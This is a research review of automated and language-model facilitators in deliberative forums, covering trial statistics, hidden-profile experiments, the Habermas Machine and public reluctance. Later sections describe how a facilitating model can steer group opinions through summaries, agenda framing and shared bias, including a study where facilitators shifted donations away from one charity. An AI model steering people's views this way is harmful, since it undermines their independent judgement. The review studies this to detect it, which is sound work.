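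If, as Nesta's result suggests, meeting online does little harm when a person facilitates, the low ratings of the Finnish automated groups probably have more to do with the software than with being at home. Jäske also found that the Finnish Zoom groups' experience of the discussion was closer to that of the face-to-face groups, which supports this explanation. The evidence on opinion shift is less clear, because opinions in Finland shifted noticeably more face to face than on Zoom, while in Britain they shifted about the same amount in both formats.

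### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

An earlier abstract on the Finnish trial, by Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues, includes the hypotheses that opinion changes and knowledge gains do not differ between the three arms. Standard tests are poorly suited to confirming such hypotheses, because they assume there is no difference and check for evidence against that assumption. A small study, or one with noisy measurements, is more likely to miss a real difference and so appear to confirm the hypotheses.

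What matters is how large a difference a study could have detected. Suppose the 671 Finns had been in three equal arms of about 224, and the researchers compared two of them using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Suppose they also wanted 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result if there is a real difference. The smallest difference they could detect that reliably is:

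2.8 × √(2 ÷ 224) = just under 0.27 standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the power.

This calculation treats participants as independent, but the ten people in a room hear the same arguments, so their opinions may move together. If 5 percent of the variation in opinion change is between rooms (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the variance of each arm's average increases by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45. The smallest detectable difference then grows by a factor of √1.45, or about 1.2, to 0.32 standard deviations.

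This example assumes equal arms, rooms of exactly ten and a correlation of 0.05. If individual changes in opinion are also assumed to have a standard deviation of three points on the Finnish scale, the result of 0.32 standard deviations is about one point. But average support for drug consumption rooms rose by only 0.7 points in the whole event. If automated moderation had eliminated a shift of that size in one arm, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

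The one-point gap between the platform and Zoom on fuel prices would be statistically significant under these assumptions, even after correcting for testing four topics. The gaps on the other three topics would be too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, though the true differences may not be zero.

Researchers who want to demonstrate parity can use an equivalence test instead. Before the study, they set the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say half a point. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, and claim parity only if the whole interval lies within that margin. In the example, a 95 percent interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero would not establish parity to within half a point.

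Halving the interval would take four times as many people, or about 900 per arm. The automated arm could add them at little extra cost, but the human arm would need moderators for 90 rooms. The cost of human moderators, which is what makes automation attractive, therefore makes it hard to prove that automation is as good.

Nesta acknowledges that its data do not prove the two settings identical. It argues that because the trial could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, any difference it missed elsewhere is probably smaller. This does not follow, because the smallest difference a trial can detect on each question depends on how much people's answers to that question vary. Discussion quality also averaged 4.76 out of 5, so even perfect workshops could have scored only 0.24 points higher, which leaves little room to distinguish a good facilitator from an outstanding one.

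### Which measures support parity

The evidence that automated moderation matches human moderation is strongest for the direction in which opinions change, which was the same in all three Finnish arms on all four topics. Parity is plausible for overall satisfaction, which was high everywhere, and for learning, if one accepts a somewhat smaller gain. The evidence for parity is weakest on whether participants feel heard and whether they find the moderation fair. These findings apply only to rule-based moderation.

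Researchers have done little to test whether automated moderation equalizes speaking time as well as human moderators do. The official Finnish results come from surveys, and participants don't always judge accurately who talked most. Young Jee Kim used more direct evidence in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (2025), which Gelauff and colleagues cite among the research on the platform. She matched transcripts and participation records with speakers' survey answers to study how demographic background relates to taking part and to changing one's mind. This method can show, for example, whether graduates talk more than others in automated rooms. Researchers would also have to apply it to human-moderated rooms on the same topic to find out whether a human moderator would have narrowed the gap.

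Finnish participants thought that people in the automated groups justified their opinions less well, but that impression could be influenced by how they felt about the software. Researchers could check it by having assistants or a language model score transcripts from both online arms, ideally after combining each speaker's successive turns so that the 45-second limit does not distort the scores.

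It is also unclear whether the moderator affects what participants gain from the event. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues set out in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues* to compare participants in the three Finnish arms on political trust, attitudes to democracy, ability to see other people's perspectives and confidence in their own political influence. Participants who felt less heard might well gain less of that confidence, even if their opinions on cannabis changed just as much.

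Averages also hide the rooms where a moderator matters most. A polite group may need little more than timekeeping, but a group with a bully, or with a false claim that nobody challenges, may need a human moderator. If one ten-person room in 20 goes badly wrong, the average for the whole arm will barely change, but ten people will have wasted a weekend. Researchers could count the rooms where, for instance, one participant took more than a third of the speaking time or several people left early, and compare how often this happens with and without a human moderator.

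## What happens when a language model facilitates

A language model can respond to what people say, which a speaking queue and a timer cannot. When a participant says only that a plan "won't work", the model can prompt her to explain why. But it can also interrupt a good argument or summarise the group's views wrongly. Researchers have mostly tested such facilitators in short text chats among paid strangers, which differ greatly from a weekend of Deliberative Polling.

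The idea of using computers to facilitate groups is older than language models. In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that computers could not take over a facilitator's main functions, such as observing a group and staying aware of its feelings. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) contrast this view with later systems such as Kim and colleagues' (2021) moderator chatbot, which added structure like turn-taking to group debates. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI, a programme that Moats and Ganguly (2025) review in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. One of these teams, Deliberation at Scale, had AI facilitate small groups on video calls.

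### Reading, deciding and writing

A facilitator built on a language model repeatedly reads the conversation, decides whether to intervene and, if so, writes a message and sends it to one person or to everyone. The system in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because the paper includes its instructions.

Every ten seconds, the software checks the chat for new messages. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to GPT-5, which scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment: a summary, a nudge to somebody quiet, and a "devil's advocate" message that argues against an emerging consensus. The researchers listed what should raise or lower each score. For example, a nudge should score higher when someone has written nothing in the last eight to ten lines and lower when the group has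 just received a nudge.

If no score exceeds 70, the facilitator posts nothing. Otherwise GPT-5 writes the highest-scoring message, in fewer than 75 words. The software checks the chat again before posting. If anyone has written something new in the meantime, it discards the draft and starts again, so that the group doesn't get an outdated reply.

The researchers tested the system on pilot conversations to make sure it didn't intervene too much or too little, and they say a better-tested rule for when to intervene could improve it. Alsobay and colleagues used a simpler rule: the facilitator sent a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever someone addressed it.

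Deliberation depends more on what the model is allowed to say. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or inviting someone to speak, from content interventions, in which the facilitator adds information or judgements. Both teams tried to limit their models to process interventions, but a devil's advocate message is hard to classify as one or the other. Córdova and colleagues told GPT-5 to pick an alternative to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for it. Fishkin's moderators may ask what people on the other side would say, but they let the group answer.

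A private message from a facilitator doesn't interrupt the others or embarrass the person who gets it, but nobody else can check what it said. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested messages to one participant in a divisive political conversation, who could accept, change or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and participants' policy positions did not change. A facilitator that writes to the whole group may have more influence, but everyone can see what it writes.

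### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, first released in August 2025, is particularly useful because it includes human facilitators. Participants worked on a hidden profile task, a standard exercise in which each group member knows only some of the facts and the group has to combine them to identify the best option.

Groups of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 when each favourable fact counted as one point and each unfavourable fact as minus one. But each person saw only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

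Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions. Seventy groups had no facilitator, 71 saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, 70 had a human facilitator and 70 had GPT-4o. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. They and GPT-4o received the same basic instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities.

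| | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which everyone added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only GPT-4o significantly increased the number of facts mentioned. Groups with the model didn't write more messages, but more of their quiet members contributed. One likely reason is that the model addressed someone directly in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for humans. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never did so, perhaps because it feels rude to single out a stranger.

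The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. In at least 40 percent of the groups with GPT-4o, the facts members mentioned favoured Eldoron, but the group chose another city. Facts about Myloria, everyone's likely first favourite, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about Eldoron, which suggests that getting a quiet person to speak does little good if the others have already made up their minds.

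#### Why people found the model distracting

Participants rated GPT-4o higher than the human facilitators for both drawing out and summarising information. They also found it more distracting, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, although neither kind of facilitator got a bad rating.

The most obvious cause is the length of the model's messages, which averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans'. Over ten minutes, a group had to read about 550 words from the model, compared with roughly 80 from a person. In a shared chat, long messages also push people's contributions off the screen. Participants complained of repetition, broken flow and feeling rushed. Some were glad of the reminders to speak, but one felt the model had "singled me out".

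Designers could fix much of this with shorter messages and better timing. Being called on in front of everybody is harder to fix, because the messages that call on people probably also brought in some of the extra facts. The Stanford platform avoids the embarrassment by nudging people privately, but this has only a small effect.

### An experiment in which decisions improved

Córdova and colleagues also used a hidden profile task, in which 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 wrote privately to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) in each of the other conditions. The experiment had no human facilitators, so it doesn't show that a model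 facilitates better than a person.

The experiments differed in many ways besides the model used, so the better result with GPT-5 may not be due to its being newer than GPT-4o.

| | Choosing a city (Alsobay and colleagues) | Choosing a candidate (Córdova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| People per group | 5 | 3 |
| When the model wrote | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it rated a message as helpful enough |
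| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | A different candidate each, one of them the right one |
| What counted as correct | A majority reported the right choice | All three members voted for the right choice |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with a model | 23% | 56.5% |

The hiring task was probably easier to help with. One member's facts already favoured the right candidate, and the three members had reason to disagree from the start, which would encourage them to share their facts. The researchers had also told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. GPT-5's summaries listed the exceptional ratings mentioned so far for each candidate, so a group that had shared enough of them could find the answer almost by counting. In the city task, the right answer depended on people weighing each fact as the researchers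 intended.

Another advantage for GPT-5 was that, when it wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed which member had information on which subjects. GPT-5 wasn't given the candidates' ratings, but it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person. GPT-4o had no such list, and a facilitator in a real discussion would rarely have one either.

Part of the improvement may also come from agreement. If two members chose the right candidate and the third did not, the group counted as wrong and nobody got the bonus. Groups with GPT-5 sent nearly 60 percent more messages expressing agreement, and their votes were much more often unanimous. Groups that got private messages revealed hardly more of their private information about the right candidate than groups without a facilitator (1.9 items on average against 1.7), yet did just as well as groups with a shared facilitator.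 The model may have helped them settle on an answer that one member already had. Researchers would have to try both facilitators on the same task to find out which of these differences matters.

### Questions without a right answer

Hidden profile tasks are popular because researchers can score a group's decision against a correct answer. They can't do this when the question is whether the police should use live facial recognition, because two groups could know the same facts and reach opposite conclusions if one cared more about safety and the other more about privacy.

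More agreement is a good sign when a group is looking for the right candidate, but in a Deliberative Poll it may mean that people have given in. Using a model as devil's advocate is also riskier on a question of values. A group can check the ratings if the model argues for the wrong candidate, but it has no similar way to detect that the model regularly finds better arguments for privacy than for safety. The finding that a model can get quiet people to contribute is the most likely to carry over to discussions of values, since those groups also need to hear from everyone.

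One task in Liu, Kuo and colleagues' *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) comes closer to real deliberation. Groups of three discussed either facial recognition or work requirements for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, and did not have to agree. They also chose a charity together and negotiated how to split some money.

#### Learning from earlier discussions

Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could work out its own rules for facilitating. They first collected 432 conversations in which Gemini 3 Flash facilitated, following instructions they had written for each task. They call these "expert" prompts, but no human expert facilitated.

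The training produced a rulebook and left the model itself unchanged. A model analyzed batches of these conversations, together with participants' ratings and the outcomes, and extracted lessons that the system turned into rules. The system then took moments from other conversations and generated what a facilitator would do under the old and the new rules. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human annotators, judged which was better. The system used these judgments to revise the rules and remove harmful ones, which left 53.

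Many of the successful rules are about when the facilitator should stay quiet. For example, it should stay out of a rapid exchange and wait when one participant has asked another a question. When it does write, it should ask one person one question. Fishkin's human facilitators learned to hold back in similar ways.

In recorded conversations that the system had not learned from, the judging model rated the new rules above the hand-written instructions 61.4 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers then tried the rules on 462 new participants. The facilitator wrote a quarter fewer messages. Compared with the earlier participants, the new ones reported less friction and anger (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt about equally well heard. Fewer groups agreed on a charity or a valid split of the money, though these differences were not statistically significant.

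Participants were not randomly assigned, and the second set began with a lower opinion of AI facilitators, which may have affected their ratings. The study also did not include groups with a human facilitator or groups without a facilitator, so it shows only that one set of instructions may be somewhat better than another.

The rulebook's greatest value for deliberation may be that people can read it. An advisory committee could review the 53 rules as it would a briefing, and the system records which rules it cites for each decision. The committee still couldn't approve the messages in advance, because the model writes them during the discussion.

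### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known use of a language model in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It collects people's opinions and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, without the participants talking to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. The system consists of two specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a small and now old language model.

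Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, of 65 words on average.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from the five opinions.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and the group sees the leading drafts.
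5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the software uses the same voting rule to find the winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The models repeat the process with the critiques added, and the participants rank the revised statements.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule matters because a model that writes dozens of drafts will produce some that are nearly identical. Suppose three people prefer draft X and two prefer draft Y. Under the Borda score, which the Stanford platform uses for questions, X wins by three points to two. Now add Z, a slightly worse copy of Y that everyone ranks just below it:

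| Participants | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | X | Y | Z |
| Two people | Y | Z | X |

X now gets six points and Y seven, so Y wins even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The Habermas Machine uses a type of rule under which adding near-copies of a draft cannot change the result in this way. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, so X still wins.

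#### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. This person learned how to write group statements and could earn a bonus for each one that the group liked best. The other five saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

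The machine's advantage was modest, and the mediators it was compared with were amateurs. They also received no critiques, so the experiment can't show how well they would have revised their statements. Revision makes a difference, since in other groups participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time.

Groups became less divided after using the machine, while groups that only read one another's opinions did not. However, opinions converged in much the same way when the human mediator's statement won, so people may be responding to a good joint statement regardless of whether a person or the machine wrote it.

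The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements just reflected the majority's opinion. They used an embedding model to place opinions and statements on a line from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The method measures where a statement falls between the two sides, but not whether it includes the minority's best argument.

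#### What is missing without a conversation

The participants wrote to software and reacted to its drafts but never talked to one another, so no one had to answer a question from someone who disagreed with them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* response to the experiments, argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of deliberation.

The machine's developers accept part of this criticism. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that people may be more honest when they aren't face to face, but that the process may do little to build trust and empathy. Neighbours who approve the same text about a new road, for instance, may still not trust one another enough to carry it out. The paper leaves managing live discussion to other systems or to people. The Habermas Machine's results are therefore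 weak evidence about a model that interrupts a conversation, and vice versa.

#### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five, but the 2026 paper discusses how the machine might work for many more. Simply giving it a thousand opinions could produce a bland statement that nobody objects to. It would also be hard to check whether the statement included opinions that no participant had expressed.

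The developers propose working in layers instead. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then write a statement of common ground for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. That makes 111 statements, and anyone could compare a statement with the ones below it.

Tessler and colleagues don't discuss one weakness of deliberating in layers. A concern shared by a few people at every table may be dropped at the first stage, and then it can't return at later ones. The same can happen in the Stanford rooms, where each group sends only its favourite questions to the experts.

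A faster mediator does not reduce the work for participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention becomes the limiting factor.

Every model in these experiments is older than the strongest ones available in October 2026. Newer models may summarise better, but they are not necessarily better at a particular task. In the 2024 tests, the specially trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that was given only instructions.

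### Who would want to take part?

All of these participants had agreed to take part in paid research. A public deliberation needs people to volunteer, and some may not want an AI to run their discussion.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, ran an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to an AI and three to people. They then asked respondents how willing they would be to take part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

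Respondents were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by an AI, and they expected it to be worse. This "AI penalty", as the researchers call it, was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society or tended to think of machines as humanlike, and larger among those who worried more about AI's risks. No one used an AI system, so the study measures reactions to a description rather than to a particular model. People may also act differently when they receive a real invitation.

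People who have used such systems are more positive. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just had, including none. This suggests that familiarity matters, and that liking an AI facilitator afterwards doesn't mean it was better than the alternatives. Liu and colleagues, who asked the same people before and after, found that participants were more comfortable with the AI facilitator than they had expected to be, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but that it didn't make their discussions more productive than they had expected. Experience doesn't always improve people's opinions. In the Finnish experiment, people who had used the rule-based moderator rated it the least even-handed.

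Participants in these studies were also fairly enthusiastic from the start. Liu and colleagues' participants rated AI facilitation about 4 out of 5 on average before their first discussion. Anyone who strongly disliked the idea could have declined to take part, so we can't infer from the participants' satisfaction how the reluctant Germans would have felt afterwards.

The problem is worst when the topic of the deliberation is AI itself. Suppose half of a random sample worries about AI and half doesn't, and that 30 percent of the worried and 40 percent of the others accept an invitation to a discussion run by an AI. The worried would then make up 43 percent of the participants instead of 50 percent. Weighting by age and education would not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide follows people's attitudes to AI and cuts across the usual social groups. Organisers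 could ask about those attitudes before mentioning who or what will facilitate, then compare the people who take part with those who don't.

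## How the facilitating system can steer opinions about AI

Even if people who distrust AI join a discussion about it, the system that runs the discussion can influence what they conclude. Researchers call this "steering". It can happen unintentionally, such as when an organiser lists arguments in the order she thought of them.

On the Stanford platform, any steering would come mainly from what people set up beforehand, such as the agenda, the timetable and the wording of the speaking nudges. A language model that writes to the group can also steer it with each new message.

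### What the agenda includes

The 38 proposals at the 2023 forum on AI chatbots covered whether a chatbot may be offensive, remember past conversations or act as a romantic partner. None of the proposals in the survey addressed whether a company should release a chatbot at all, who should pay if it causes harm, or whether an outside body should inspect it before release. The omission is understandable because the forum's topic was how chatbots should treat users. But the participants spent a weekend assuming that chatbots would be part of life, which may have made more basic doubts seem irrelevant.

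The wording of proposals can also steer opinions. Chang and colleagues list the proposals in full, and several state a benefit. Participants rated whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience" and emotional cues to offer "the greatest potential support". No proposal mentioned what a company gains from the same data.

Many proposals also focused on whether the user is informed. For example, a chatbot could be as humanlike as possible with or without telling the user, and it could use emotional cues only if the user knew. This makes informing people seem like the natural remedy. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never try to influence a lonely person's feelings could give the proposal on emotional cues a low rating, but nothing on the agenda stated that position.

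An advisory committee can approve every argument on a list like this as accurate without noticing what is missing. The software cannot supply the missing arguments, because its nudges quote only arguments already on the agenda.

### What participants see first, and for how long

Organisers also decide how prominent each argument is. Gelauff and colleagues explain that an administrator selects which arguments appear by default and which appear only when a participant clicks "View details". Suppose a group is discussing whether an AI agent may shop for its user without asking each time. The default screen lists the arguments that this saves time and that the agent may buy the wrong thing. A third argument, that shops might pay the developer to favour their products, appears only after a click. Participants who are watching the speaker and the queue may never open the full list, and the group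 may then weigh only convenience against the risk of mistakes.

The administrator usually also sets the order of the arguments and the proposals. She can have the software shuffle the arguments for a proposal, and separately those against it, so that the same one does not always come first, but she still chooses which arguments to hide. The order of proposals can matter because people carry ideas from one to the next. A group that has just discussed how memory makes an agent more helpful may judge a proposal about data storage differently from a group that has just discussed a leak.

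The time available also influences opinions. The 2023 forum scheduled 3.8 hours in the rooms, or six minutes per proposal, including introductions and choosing questions for the experts. Six minutes is enough for eight full turns, but a typical room held ten people. Participants may therefore rely on the arguments on the screen more than they would in a longer discussion. The planned time for each item also includes its introductory video, so a long explanation by the organisers leaves less time for everyone else. If the question of who pays for an agent's mistakes comes last, overruns on earlier items can shorten its discussion further.

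### When a nudge helps and when it revives a weak argument

Some nudges quote the argument that the group seems to have discussed least. This restores balance when the group has overlooked something. For example, ten office workers discussing software that screens job applications may never think of applicants with disabilities, because none of the workers has a disability. A quoted argument about such applicants introduces a point that a more diverse group would probably have raised on its own.

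A group can have good reason to spend little time on an argument. Suppose someone says that a rule on screening software would be impossible to enforce, a personnel manager replies that firms already keep the necessary records, and everyone is satisfied within a minute. The facilitating system estimates how much the group has discussed an argument, not how well the argument held up, so it may quote this one to a quiet participant as if it were still open. She may then defend an argument she didn't choose, simply because the system asked her about it.

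A nudge to discuss an argument is easiest to justify when nobody has raised it. A nudge is harder to justify after a brief discussion, because the software cannot distinguish an argument the group has answered from one it has ignored. Nudges are riskier on questions of fact. If the agenda lists three strong arguments and three weak ones, giving all six equal attention favours the weak ones.

The rule's effect also depends on the opinions that participants bring. In Brazil in 2023, more than three-quarters of participants already thought that AI had a positive impact. If they talked mostly about its benefits, the nudges would mostly have quoted criticisms, whereas a sceptical sample would have received more arguments in favour. This could be fair to both samples, but the platform would be encouraging them differently under the same rule.

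So far, nudges seem to have only a minor influence. They prompt few extra requests to speak, but participants also read nudges they do not act on, and nobody has measured how this affects their opinions. People can become more favourable to AI without nudges. In the United States in November 2025, the share with a positive view rose by nine points while a software fault hid every nudge.

### What a language model stresses or leaves out

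A language model that facilitates a discussion can influence it without saying anything false. Suppose a group is discussing whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. Two members want a licence, two worry about small firms, and one wants to stop the training altogether. The model might write that the group is looking for a balance between safety and innovation. This summary describes four members fairly well, but it leaves out the fifth and makes her view sound like a departure from the group's task. She can object, but only by interrupting the discussion.

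AI systems can change minds when that is their task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Facilitators are usually instructed not to persuade anyone, so this finding shows what a system could do, not what a facilitator does in practice.

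### An experiment with real donations

The most direct evidence on what happens in practice comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. It describes two studies in which groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. The studies had 879 participants in total, counting twice the 3 percent who took part twice.

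Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members privately divided a budget between the charities, discussed the division in a text chat for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final choices. Participants knew that groups that agreed more had more influence on the donations.

The first study, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three models received the same short prompt, which told them to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. The second study, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared three conditions, which each group experienced in random order:

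- no facilitator
- a facilitator that summarised members' views and named their disagreements
- a "principles" facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and intervened when it found one

The prompts for both facilitators in the second study called them neutral and told them not to introduce ideas of their own.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

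consensus score = (300 × alpha + 100) ÷ 4

Agreement at the level of chance therefore scores 25. The table gives the main results of the second study.

| | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Turns taken by the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' turns) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
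| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Change in one charity's share, in points | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus. There was little room for improvement, because members reached complete agreement in at least half of the discussions without a facilitator.

Participants preferred rounds with a facilitator, and many wrote that it had included everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' turns were no more equal than without a facilitator. The principles facilitator decided 251 times to invite quieter members after diagnosing uneven participation, though it did not always post a message. The evidence that participants felt more included is mixed, because it comes from their comments, and their ratings of whether they had felt heard were no higher with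 a facilitator. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more, but their surveys contain no question about trust.

#### The charity that lost money

The charity in the last row of the table is the Global Fund for Women. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and a loss of 5.5 percentage points is substantial. The amount of money was small because the budgets were small. If every group had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study gave away. But a shift of 5.5 points on a survey question about AI policy could turn a narrow majority into a minority.

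The researchers had not planned this analysis, so they describe it as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 differences to test, and about one would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.1 percent. But members of a group tend to finish with nearly the same split, so three members provide little more evidence than one. If the test treated them as independent, correcting for this would raise a p-value of exactly 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. The finding justifies a new study designed to test for steering, but it does not establish the size of the effect.

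It is also unclear how the facilitators changed the way groups split the money. After reading the conversations, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which made them seem more official. If one member suggests giving a charity nothing and the facilitator lists that split beside the others, the group may start to bargain from it. This explanation would best fit a facilitator that summarises, but the principles facilitator, which was not told to summarise, caused the larger shift.

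The instructions meant to keep the summariser neutral are another possible source of bias. One of their sample messages was that "everyone wants to help people over planet". Several of the nine charities protect animals or the environment, so a model that imitated this example too closely would favour the others. The example cannot explain why a women's charity lost money, and it may have had no effect.

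In the first study, the models dominated the conversation. In an average discussion, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words while the three participants wrote about 100 between them. With Gemini, the model wrote 539 words and the participants wrote 116. Participants preferred these two models to Claude, which wrote much less, so picking a facilitator by popularity could give it more opportunities to steer participants' opinions.

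Five-minute chats about charities are very different from a weekend of deliberation on AI. With more time, people could notice and correct a wrong summary, or they could read many more summaries and have their opinions shift further. Most participants in the chats probably had no firm opinion on how to divide money between three charities they had just read about. Opinions on chatbots in schools may be harder to change, but many people have no firm opinion yet on what an AI agent should remember.

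### One model in every room

Human moderators steer groups too. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) studied this experimentally, using moderators who were not neutral. Parisi and colleagues instead instructed their facilitators to be neutral. They had no human facilitators for comparison, so the charity results cannot show whether a model steers more than a person would.

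Even if a model steered each group less than the average human moderator does, it could distort the overall result more. Suppose each human moderator shifts her group's support for a proposal by about five points, some up and some down. Over many groups, most of these shifts cancel out. If the same model shifts every group five points in the same direction, the overall result also shifts by five points, however many groups there are.

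Real moderators fall somewhere in between, because people whom one university trains may share some opinions about technology. If *s* is the typical size of a moderator's bias, *n* the number of rooms, each with its own moderator, and *r* the correlation between the biases of any two moderators, the typical error in the overall average is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

| Typical error when each moderator's bias is about 5 points | 10 rooms | 100 rooms | 1,000 rooms |
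|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated biases (*r* = 0) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partly shared biases (*r* = 0.2) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| The same bias in every room (*r* = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The middle row shows a risk for human moderation as well, since even a modest shared bias stops a larger deliberation from becoming much more accurate. Organisers can reduce this bias by recruiting moderators with different backgrounds, but they cannot do the equivalent with a single model. Using several models may help less than it seems if their developers trained them on similar text.

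Each facilitator in the second study discussed the Global Fund for Women with about 75 groups, and the shifts did not cancel out across them. A model may still affect groups differently. If it simply repeats whatever unusual proposal comes up, it could help a charity in one group and harm it in the next.

Shared bias is also harder to notice. If one moderator in 50 favours a proposal, her room's result may stand out, but if a model favours it in every room, all the rooms will agree and the result will look reliable. Agreement between countries can mislead in the same way. The four national samples in 2023 all discussed the same proposals and arguments, so where their opinions moved together, the agenda may have been the cause.

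A shared bias is at least easier to correct. Once researchers find it, they can improve every room by changing one prompt, whereas they would have to retrain fifty human moderators one at a time.

### When a company has a stake in the answer

Finding a language model whose developer has no particular interest in the topic is much harder for a deliberation about AI than for one about fuel taxes. If participants discuss whether AI developers should be liable for harm, the company that developed the facilitating model has a direct interest in what they conclude.

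An AI company could steer opinions about AI without deliberately rigging its model. Its staff choose how the model describes risk, which criticisms it presents as reasonable and when it uses cautious language, and they may make these choices in good faith while sharing their employer's view of the technology. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict, because a developer might prefer light regulation or might welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors cannot afford.

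Experiments on language-model facilitators have not established whether a facilitator can steer opinions about AI, because most used other topics, such as charities, fictional cities and candidates for a professorship. Liu and colleagues' discussions of facial recognition came closest, but the study had no unfacilitated groups for comparison, so it cannot show whether the model changed anyone's opinion of the technology. Measuring a model's own answers on AI policy would give only limited evidence, since a model may have a clear preference and still facilitate fairly, or steer a group through careless summaries without having any preference.

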